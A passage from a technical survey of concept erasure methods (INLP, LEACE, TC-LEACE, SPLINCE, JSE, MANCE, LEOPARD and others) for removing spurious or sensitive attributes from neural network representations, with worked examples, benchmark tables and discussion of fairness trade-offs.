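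For logistic loss the game has no such formula, and the search is difficult because the set of projection matrices is not convex. The team's method, R-LACE, searches a larger convex set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates gradient steps for θ and P, moving P back into the set after each step.

The table gives results on the biographies, using frozen BERT representations. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

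| | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |

Removing one well-chosen direction hid gender from linear classifiers with almost no loss of task accuracy. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) needed to remove about 100 directions and lowered task accuracy by seven points. In both cases, the gender gap in the model's decisions shrank much less than the accuracy of predicting gender did, so hiding an attribute from a linear probe does not by itself make decisions fair.

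*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) presents *Mean Projection*, which finds a direction to remove without any training. The direction is the difference between the average representations of the two attribute values. In the example, these averages are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), so Mean Projection removes the same direction as before. On word vectors, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

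### Linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that matching the averages is enough to *linearly guard* an attribute. A representation linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for every convex loss, including squared loss and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

A representation linearly guards a categorical attribute exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute, or equivalently, when the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute.

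To see why the two conditions are equivalent, let zⱼ be 1 for examples with attribute value j and 0 for the rest. Then

Cov(hᵢ, zⱼ) = P(zⱼ = 1) · (E[hᵢ | zⱼ = 1] − E[hᵢ])

which is zero exactly when the average for value j equals the overall average.

Suppose the average representation is the same for every attribute value j, and take any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, its average over the examples with value j is at least the loss at their average representation (Jensen's inequality). That representation is the same for every j, so the predictor does no better than a constant. Conversely, if a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that constant predictor, which happens only if the averages are equal.

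The theorem gives a simple test for any linear eraser. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of h and the attribute. The covariances after erasure are PK, so the eraser works exactly when PK = 0. Meeting this condition requires removing at most k − 1 dimensions for an attribute with k values, and only one for a binary attribute. The condition does not determine P completely, because many projections remove the same dimensions but move the points to different places.

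### The LEACE formula

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear eraser that satisfies PK = 0 with the smallest average squared change to the representation. Belrose and colleagues derived it in closed form:

r(h) = h − W⁺ Π W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, W is the pseudoinverse square root of S, the covariance matrix of h, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. Using pseudoinverses lets the formula work even if some directions have no variance. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WK.

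1. **Whiten.** Subtract the average and multiply by W. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. **Project.** Apply Π, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the attribute.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺ to express that part in the original coordinates.
4. **Subtract.** Take the result away from h.

In the example, μ = 0 and K = (0.8, 1). The matrix S has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so W has 1.491 on the diagonal and −0.745 elsewhere. W⁺ has 0.894 on the diagonal and 0.447 elsewhere.

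Whitening turns (c, b) into (1.491c − 0.745b, 1.491b − 0.745c). The next step projects this vector onto WK = (0.447, 0.894), which has length 1. Its component along WK is 0.447(1.491c − 0.745b) + 0.894(1.491b − 0.745c). The c terms cancel, leaving b, so the projected vector is (0.447b, 0.894b). Unwhitening gives (0.8b, b), and subtracting this from (c, b) leaves (c − 0.8b, 0).

| c | b | Share of images | c − 0.8b |
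|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | +0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | +1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

The remaining number has the same sign as c in all four cases. Its average over water backgrounds is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · (−1.8) = 0, and over land backgrounds it is 0.9 · (−0.2) + 0.1 · 1.8 = 0. The averages match, so the result linearly guards b.

Unlike the earlier methods, LEACE uses two directions. It measures the attribute along the least-squares predictor, here (0, 1), and subtracts along the covariance direction, here (0.8, 1). INLP uses the predictor for both steps, and Mean Projection uses the covariance direction for both. In this example, the average squared change is 1.64 for LEACE, 1.78 for Mean Projection, and 2 for INLP, which removes the entire representation.

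This advantage does not affect predictions if the head is refitted without a penalty on its weights. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that two projections that remove the same subspace then lead to identical predictions. LEACE and Mean Projection are such a pair, and in the example both keep only c − 0.8b. The predictions generally differ if the head is refitted with a weight penalty or the old head is left in place.

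LEACE and Mean Projection can lead the same head to opposite predictions. Suppose the old head computes c + 2b, relying mostly on the background. After LEACE, its score is c − 0.8b, which has the right sign in all four cases. After Mean Projection, its score is (0.61 − 2 · 0.49)(c − 0.8b), or about −0.37(c − 0.8b), which has the wrong sign in all four.

On the biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance by removing one direction, and it ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though a linear classifier still could not predict gender from the representations better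 than chance.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Part of the explanation may be that guardedness concerns averages over the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each occupation. A guarded attribute can still be predictable within one class. In the bird example, the erased value for waterbirds is 0.2 on water and 1.8 on land, so a linear classifier trained only on waterbirds can identify the background perfectly.

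*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when two-valued labels and attributes are associated. A representation whose average differs between the classes cannot linearly guard the attribute both overall and within each class. INLP's developers had partly anticipated the problem and, for the biographies, trained each classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

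He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes only the covariance within each class. In the example, with the bird as the class label, it returns (c, 0.8c), which preserves the bird exactly and contains no information about the background beyond what the bird provides. TC-LEACE seems better suited to correcting a shortcut than ordinary LEACE, but fitting it requires examples labeled with both class and attribute.

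Guardedness also concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. In the example, a classifier that guesses "water" whenever c − 0.8b is positive is right 90% of the time, because it recovers c. Logistic regression would not find this rule, since the rare exceptions have values large enough to cancel the benefit of any slope. But this guess is possible with any representation from which a head can identify the bird. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, construct a more extreme case, in which the predictions of a multiclass classifier reveal a binary attribute almost completely.

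The averages match exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. show that, for a strong signal, the squared difference remaining on new data scales with d/n in whitened coordinates, where d is the dimension of the representation and n is the number of fitting examples. The representation must also stay frozen, because further training can move the attribute into directions the old projection does not cover. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) therefore refits LEACE every five epochs.

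### Concept scrubbing

A linear guarantee suits the last layer, where the head is linear. If someone erases an attribute earlier in the network, the later layers can rebuild it, because they are nonlinear. In the example, v = c − 0.8b takes a different value in each of the four cases, so it still determines b. A layer with two rectified linear units and a connection that passes v along unchanged can compute

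b = −1.25 − 1.25v + 6.25 · max(0, v + 0.2) − 6.25 · max(0, v − 0.2)

A language model has another route, since its attention layers can infer a word's properties from the words around it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that later layers of BERT can recover information removed from an earlier one. They used INLP to remove part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from one layer, then trained probes on the layers after it. The probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy when the information was removed from one of the first seven layers, compared with 16.6 to 46.4 points when it was removed from a deeper layer. The pattern reversed when they masked the word in the input, so recovery depends on what information is still available to the later layers.

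*Concept scrubbing*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced together with LEACE, erases the attribute at every layer in turn. It runs a labelled dataset through the first layer, fits LEACE to the resulting vectors and applies it. It then passes the edited vectors to the next layer and repeats. Erasure at one layer changes the input to all later ones, so erasers fitted separately to the unmodified network could miss part of the attribute.

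INLP can destroy too much of a representation when erasing an attribute. With 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from a single BERT layer, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part-of-speech information. Erasing it from one layer at a time had the largest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

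LEACE caused a different problem in early scrubbing experiments. It measures and subtracts along different directions, so it can make vectors longer, and at some layers they grew until the network's output became NaN (not a number). Mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection that removes the same directions solved this, with the proportions chosen so that the total variance did not increase. The mixture still guards the attribute because PK = 0 for both projections.

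The main experiment tested how much language models rely on part-of-speech information. The team scrubbed it from the input of every block in seven models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and the same number for evaluation. They measured how well each model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. As controls, they removed random subspaces of the same size, and they repeated the scrubbing with an orthogonal projection called SAL. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

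| | No erasure | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions made little difference, while scrubbing with LEACE multiplied the loss by 2.5 to 5 in these four models. This is good evidence that the models use the directions that encode part of speech, but weaker evidence of how much they depend on part of speech itself. SAL did far more damage than LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to harm to other useful features. LEACE probably causes some of this harm too, because the smallest change to a representation in squared distance is not necessarily the smallest change in what later layers compute. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted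 text worse than token frequencies alone, which contain no information about context. Missing information cannot explain that result, so part of the loss must come from disrupting the network.

Part of speech is also much broader than a typical shortcut, and it is legitimately useful to a language model. The experiment therefore did not test whether scrubbing can remove a narrow spurious feature while leaving the rest of the model working. Belrose and colleagues list tests on narrower concepts as future work.

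## What else is lost when a feature is removed?

Concept erasure should delete one attribute and leave the rest of the representation unchanged. This is hard when the attribute is correlated with the core feature. Shortcuts always are, because the network learns them from that correlation. For example, if the type of bird is correlated with the background, a method that searches the data for the background tends to find some information about the bird too.

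### Why a background probe also uses the bird

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe for the background can use the bird even when the background features predict it perfectly on their own. They assume that the representation splits cleanly into core coordinates and concept coordinates, and that a linear classifier on the concept coordinates alone predicts the concept without error. They further assume that, among the examples closest to that classifier's boundary, the core coordinates also separate the concept's values. A maximum-margin probe, which logistic regression approaches on separable data, then gives the core coordinates some weight.

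A small example shows why a classifier trained to identify the background may also use the bird. Describe each image by a pair (c, b), where c is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and b is positive for water and negative for land, with a larger magnitude for more vivid scenery. Typical images have faint scenery, with waterbirds on water at (1, 1) and landbirds on land at (−1, −1). The exceptions have vivid scenery, with landbirds on water at (−1, 3) and waterbirds on land at (1, −3). The weights (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both identify every background correctly. With (0, 1), the typical images are nearest the boundary, at a distance of 1. Using the bird as well moves them further away, so with (0.5, 0.5) every image is at least 1.41 from the boundary, and maximum-margin training gives these weights instead.

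INLP projects out whatever direction the probe uses, so here it would remove c + b and keep c − b. Suppose the existing head ignored the background and its score was c. After the projection its score is (c − b)/2, which does depend on the background. That score is zero for all the typical images, and a waterbird in front of a fairly vivid lake (b = 2) scores −0.5, so it is classified as a landbird. Because c − b still predicts the background of the exceptions, a second round would remove that too and leave nothing.

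Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round of INLP either mixes the core and spurious features or damages only the core one, and that later rounds cannot repair this. They have a similar result for adversarial removal, which trains a representation to be useful for the task while preventing a classifier from predicting the concept. A representation that keeps part of the concept can leave the concept classifier no more accurate than a representation that keeps none of it, while giving the task classifier a larger margin. Under further assumptions about the examples near the boundary, training favors the representation that keeps part of the concept.

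The experiments drop these assumptions. The team trained text classifiers only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. The team then applied INLP using data in which the label and concept agreed in a fraction κ of examples, with κ ranging from 0.5 to 0.99.

- On a synthetic task (does a sentence contain a number word?) with sentence length as the concept, accuracy fell to 50%, a random guess, at every κ. It fell faster when κ was higher.
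- On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every κ above 0.5.
- On two Twitter tasks, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% at every κ above 0.5.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task with κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop after a few rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started. Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, though much of that reliance remained, and made no significant difference on the Twitter tasks.

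These results also weaken the inference behind Amnesic Probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that a network used the removed attribute. Here accuracy dropped even though the classifiers had not used the attribute.

LEACE avoids errors from a trained probe, but it has a related problem. In the four-case example used to explain it, where b is always +1 or −1, LEACE turns (c, b) into (c − 0.8b, 0). A clean head's score therefore changes from c to c − 0.8b. Its size falls to 0.2 for typical images and rises to 1.8 for exceptions. Some change of this kind is unavoidable because most water images show waterbirds. A useful bird score can therefore have the same average on both backgrounds only if the background shifts it or changes how well it separates the birds.

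### Separating the features before removing one

Knowing exactly where the spurious feature is in an image does not make it easy to remove from the representation. Darbinyan and colleagues used outlines of the bird in every Waterbirds training image to measure how strongly each coordinate of the representation responded to bird and background pixels. Discarding the background coordinates helped a ResNet-50 somewhat but did not help DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels.

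With the linear transformation they learned instead, the ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.7%, close to the 82.9% reached by a head fitted to images with balanced backgrounds. They trained the transformation with a penalty on statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part of the representation, but only on a training set resampled to have equal groups. On the original data, where bird and background are associated, the same penalty would have pushed information about the bird out of the bird part.

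Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, look for both features at once. Their method, JSE, fits one logistic regression for the bird label y and one for the background label z, and requires the two weight vectors to be perpendicular:

min over w_y ⊥ w_z of Σᵢ [ℓ(w_y·hᵢ + b_y, yᵢ) + ℓ(w_z·hᵢ + b_z, zᵢ)]

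In the example with vivid and faint scenery, a background vector of (1, 1) would force the bird vector to be (1, −1), which gives every typical image a score of zero. Using information about the bird to improve the background regression now makes the bird regression worse.

Each feature may occupy several directions, so JSE runs two nested loops. The inner loop finds bird directions and projects them out until none are left, which yields a background direction with no bird information. The outer loop removes that direction and starts again. A direction counts as background only if it passes two statistical tests: it must predict the background better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the bird. INLP uses only the first test.

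On Waterbirds and CelebA test sets without the spurious correlation, JSE beat INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and adversarial removal, especially when the correlation in training was strong. On a version of MultiNLI with "!!" as the spurious feature, it matched LEACE and R-LACE. But when Holstege and colleagues repeated the test with a clean classifier on that dataset, JSE was the only method that did not lower accuracy. They also found that, as the small examples predict, heads did much worse on the common pairings of bird and background than on the rare ones after INLP, LEACE or R-LACE.

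JSE needs labels for both features and assumes that they occupy perpendicular directions, or at least that perpendicular parts of them carry enough information. It also gives up linear guardedness. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLINCE (at first called SPLICE) to keep that guarantee. Its projection P satisfies two conditions:

P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

The first is the condition for guarding the attribute. The second preserves the covariance with the task label. Among all such projections, SPLINCE changes the representation least, and it has a closed form:

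P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

W is the whitening matrix from LEACE. The columns of U span the whitened directions that do not covary with the attribute. The columns of V span the whitened covariance with the label, plus every direction that covaries with neither the attribute nor the label. Replacing V with U gives LEACE.

In the four-case example, the representation's covariances are (1, 0.8) with the bird and (0.8, 1) with the background, and SPLINCE maps (c, b) to (c − 0.8b)/0.36 times (1, 0.8). A clean head then gives scores of magnitude 0.56 to typical images and 5 to exceptions. The covariance with the bird is still 1, as required, but exceptions account for half of it despite being only 10% of images. The average squared change is 4.56, compared with 1.64 for LEACE. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that their condition can distort representations and that the method sometimes fails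 in a network's middle layers.

SPLINCE can improve on LEACE only if the head is left unchanged or is refitted with a weight penalty. One test with an unchanged head measured how strongly Llama language models prefer "he" to "she" after a sentence about someone's profession, and how much that preference depends on gender stereotype (as with "plumber") and on factual gender (as with "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in the stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

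| | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, but SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raised the factual effect well above its original level.

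*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures the share of one concept's recoverability that is lost when LEACE erases another. In the four-case example this is 64%, because a linear predictor can explain only 36% of the variance in c after the erasure. Reducing the overlap between concepts before applying existing erasers raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage of the erased concept.

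### Keeping edits close to real representations

JSE and SPLINCE protect a labelled feature, but a representation also contains many unlabelled ones. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tries to protect these by keeping edited representations near the region that real inputs occupy. It assumes that this region is a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that moving along it harms other features less than leaving it does.

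MANCE trains a small nonlinear network to predict the unwanted concept, then repeats three steps for every representation x.

1. Find the nearest unedited representations and compute the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the manifold around x.
2. Take the gradient of the concept prediction with respect to x and keep only the part along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. Call the resulting unit vector u.
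3. Replace x with x − λ(x·u)u. The step size λ is as large as possible without moving x further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours, up to a fixed maximum.

The method retrains the concept predictor every eight rounds because removing the easiest signal can expose others. The two stronger variants first apply LEACE, and the strongest also removes the largest covariance differences between the two concept values.

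Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE on 13 language models with three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), and on 40 face attributes. They measured leakage as how far a new nonlinear probe's accuracy exceeded that of guessing the majority class, and damage as the loss of accuracy on a control label, such as occupation when erasing gender. With at most one point of damage allowed, LEACE alone left an average of 19.1 points of leakage across the language settings, and adding MANCE reduced this to 1.5. With three points allowed, the strongest variant stayed within the limit in 37 of 39 settings, where leakage averaged 0.0 points.

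To test the role of the manifold, Avitan and colleagues ran the strongest variant with unrestricted gradient steps. This version left 5.7 to 10.0 points of leakage and often exceeded the damage limit. But it also replaced the individually limited steps with one global step size, so step size may explain some of the difference. The control labels cover only a few of the features that an edit could damage. MANCE takes about eight minutes, while LEACE takes seconds.

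### Erasing an attribute within each class

The conflict that He and colleagues found between guarding an attribute overall and guarding it within each class extends beyond linear erasers. If a two-valued label is associated with a two-valued attribute, a representation that is informative about the label but fully independent of the attribute must still reveal something about the attribute among examples with the same label. For example, a representation that identified surgeons but revealed nothing about gender overall would have to reveal something about gender among surgeons or among everyone else.

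The reason is that the covariance between a representation and an attribute has two sources. In the four-case example it splits as follows:

(0.8, 1) = (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64)

The first part is the covariance among birds of the same kind, which is what the representation reveals about the background beyond the bird itself. The second part exists only because waterbirds are more often on water, and it points along the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird. LEACE has to bring the sum to zero, so it must cancel some of the bird. Erasing within each class brings only the first part to zero. In general,

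Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)k₀ + q k₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where q is the share of examples in class 1, and k, ρ and μ are each class's covariance with the attribute, average attribute and average representation. TC-LEACE uses the LEACE formula but projects onto the whitened k₀ and k₁, so it removes up to two dimensions. In the example it leaves a clean head's score at exactly c, which neither LEACE nor SPLINCE does.

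He and colleagues compared the two targets on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The table gives AUCs. The last two rows show how well an attacker who knows the diagnosis can detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

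| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear classifier, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. LEACE made treated lungs harder to detect than untreated ones, though they had been easier before. The bird example showed the same shift against common pairings. Some of the performance that TC-LEACE preserved might have come from the tube shortcut, but TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

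TC-LEACE helps most when the label and attribute are strongly associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, it avoided about two thirds of the relevant loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs and almost none in the rest. The overall improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shortcuts usually involve a strong association, so the method should help most with them. But it needs enough examples of every group, and each fit on the X-ray data had only about 100 images showing a tube but no collapsed lung.

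### When removing the feature is the wrong aim

Even an eraser that removed exactly the spurious feature could make a model worse. Khani and Liang (2021) studied this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Such a model can fit its training data in many ways, and including a spurious feature changes which fit it learns.

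Suppose the true target is y = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so y = 1 and s = 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 on z₁ and 0.5 on s. Without s, the model puts a weight of 1 on z₁. Two new people both have y = 2.

| | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|
| z = (1, 1, 0), s = 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| z = (1, 0, 1), s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

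Removing s raises the error for the first person from 0.5 to 1 and lowers it for the second from 1.5 to 1. The training data contained no information about z₂ or z₃, and s happened to predict one well and the other badly. If the two people represent two groups, removal increases the error for one group and reduces it for the other.

Jones and Glocker prove more generally that removal lowers performance when deployment data match the training data. They assume that ordinary training encodes only information that helps to predict the label. Removal is *effective* if it takes away sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded, so this information must have helped on the training data, beyond what the core feature provides. Removal is *harmless* if it loses nothing that helps to predict the label in deployment. When the two distributions are the same, the sensitive information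 also helps in deployment, so effective removal cannot be harmless.

The proof is sound, but real networks do not satisfy its assumption. Networks trained on Waterbirds encode the background although the bird alone determines the label, so they contain information that the best predictor would not use. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, found similarly unneeded information in chest X-ray networks. Probes could recover the protected attribute with an AUC of 0.98. Reducing that AUC to between 0.60 and 0.64 lowered the AUC for disease by only about 0.01.

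Fully removing group information from a representation forces some prediction errors when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions made from it, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. For example, if 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease, the error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, and all of that error may fall on one group. This bound doesn't apply when the distributions are made to match only among people with the same outcome.

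Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks, after removing half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer positives. Each cell below gives the task AUC, then the gap between groups in error rates given the true outcome, where 0 means no gap.

| | Ordinary training | Same distribution overall | Same distribution within each outcome |
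|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.08 |
| Dutch | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.04 |
| Oedema (X-ray) | 0.84 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, removing group information overall created a large gap where there had hardly been one, but on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks it narrowed the gap. Removing group information within each outcome gave a smaller gap than removing it overall on every dataset but one, which had fewer than 80 rows for one of the groups. It also lowered the AUC less on all five tabular datasets, and by about the same amount on the X-ray tasks. However, it usually made the predicted risks less well calibrated across groups, and it can hide real differences, for example if one group's patients tend to be more severely ill.

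### Using the feature, and when to remove it anyway

A biased feature is informative whenever P(y | c, b) differs from P(y | c), where c now stands for all the core features and b for the biased ones. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, argue that a model should then learn how the feature relates to the label in its new environment instead of discarding it. They build on an earlier method, Stable Feature Boosting, which uses the core features' predictions ŷ as provisional labels for unlabelled deployment data. Those predictions contain errors, which the method corrects for:

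P(y = 1 | b) = [P(ŷ = 1 | b) + h₀ − 1] / (h₀ + h₁ − 1)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the shares of true negatives and true positives that ŷ gets right.

In the two-feature example from the start, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%. If the correlation reverses in deployment, the shortcut is right only 5% of the time. Among cases where the shortcut is +1, the core feature then predicts +1 in 0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.1 = 14%. The formula gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.05, which is the correct probability that the label is +1. The model can then be right 95% of the time by predicting the opposite of the shortcut, compared with 90% for a model without the shortcut and 5% for the original model.

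This works only if the core features are reliable, if they are independent of the biased ones given the label, and if the labels are about as common in deployment as in training. Li and colleagues relax some of these conditions. They learn the label frequencies instead of fixing them, and they combine predictors trained on different environments by using the biased features to estimate which environment an example comes from. They report better results on synthetic data and standard benchmarks than methods that use only invariant features. Stable Feature Boosting still needs a batch of unlabelled deployment data before it can adapt, so it could not adapt in time for a hospital's first patient.

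The case for removal is strongest when a developer expects the correlation to break and cannot adapt the model afterwards. In the two-feature example, removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by five points if nothing changes and raises it by 40 if the shortcut becomes uninformative. If those are the only two possibilities, removal gives higher expected accuracy when the chance of a change is greater than one in nine.

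Faulty training labels can also create such a shift. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one patient group as negative, trained disease classifiers on the result, and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy did not drop significantly on image datasets where a network could identify the group only with an AUC below 0.9. Where the group was easier to identify, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy, because the network could learn a separate, wrong rule for it. Removing information about the group should help in that situation, since the network would mostly lose information about the labelling errors.

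## Is the feature gone, or only hidden?

A representation can contain all the information about an attribute even when no linear predictor can detect it. In the four-case bird example, LEACE left the single number v = c − 0.8b, where c is the bird and b the background. The size of v is 0.2 when bird and background match and 1.8 when they do not. The sign of v gives the bird, and reversing that sign whenever the size exceeds 1 gives the background in every case. LEACE has deleted no information here, only arranged the values so that no linear predictor can use the background.

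Real representations behave similarly. He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of CelebA portraits from four pretrained networks, using 85 pairs of a task label and an attribute to erase. On new images, linear classifiers detected the erased attribute with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the pretrained network, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among images with the same task label, attackers kept more than 90% of their pre-erasure advantage over chance.

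### What deletion would require

LEACE makes the average representation the same for every value of the attribute. Deleting the attribute requires the whole distribution of representations to be the same, so that the representation is statistically independent of the attribute and no predictor of any kind can do better than guessing.

In the bird example, meeting this condition also removes all information about the bird. Of the images with water, 90% are (1, 1) and 10% are (−1, 1). Of those with land, 90% are (−1, −1) and 10% are (1, −1). A non-constant function of the pair has the same distribution on both backgrounds only if it gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) one value and the two exceptions another. This leaves only the product c · b, which shows whether bird and background match. Half of the matching images show waterbirds, so the product contains no information about the bird.

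An eraser that adds randomness can do slightly better. The bound on error rates in the previous section then requires a classifier's error rates on the two backgrounds to add up to at least 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%, whereas a classifier using the original representation identified every bird. The bound is looser when the label and the attribute are less strongly associated.

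### Matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aim for independence while keeping the eraser itself linear. Their method, LEOPARD, projects each representation onto r dimensions with P = UUᵀ, where the r columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1. Training chooses U to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the projected representations of the two attribute groups:

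MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random members of one group, y and y′ are random members of the other, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) measures how similar two vectors are. If the groups have the same distribution, members of different groups are on average as similar as members of the same group, so the MMD is zero. With this k, it is zero only in that case. The stronger version of LEOPARD first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, because the basic version did not reliably remove strong linear signals.

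LEOPARD removed 618 of the 768 dimensions in BERT representations of the biographies to prevent nonlinear probes from predicting gender. This lowered a neural probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where chance is 53.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on occupation from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEACE had to remove only one dimension to prevent linear probes from predicting gender.

LEOPARD did less well at erasing race from representations of tweets. Two earlier nonlinear erasers hid race better and kept more accuracy on sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection, which can remove a nonlinearly encoded attribute only by discarding a large subspace. The bird example is an extreme case because the product c · b is not a linear function of the pair, so the only projection that deletes the background deletes everything.

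### Removing dependence gradually

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a nonlinear eraser, Obliviator, and measures what else is lost at each stage of erasure. Obliviator uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends the covariance test behind LEACE. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the attribute. In the bird example, v has zero covariance with the background, but the nonlinear rule that recovers the background from v has a covariance of 1 with the background.

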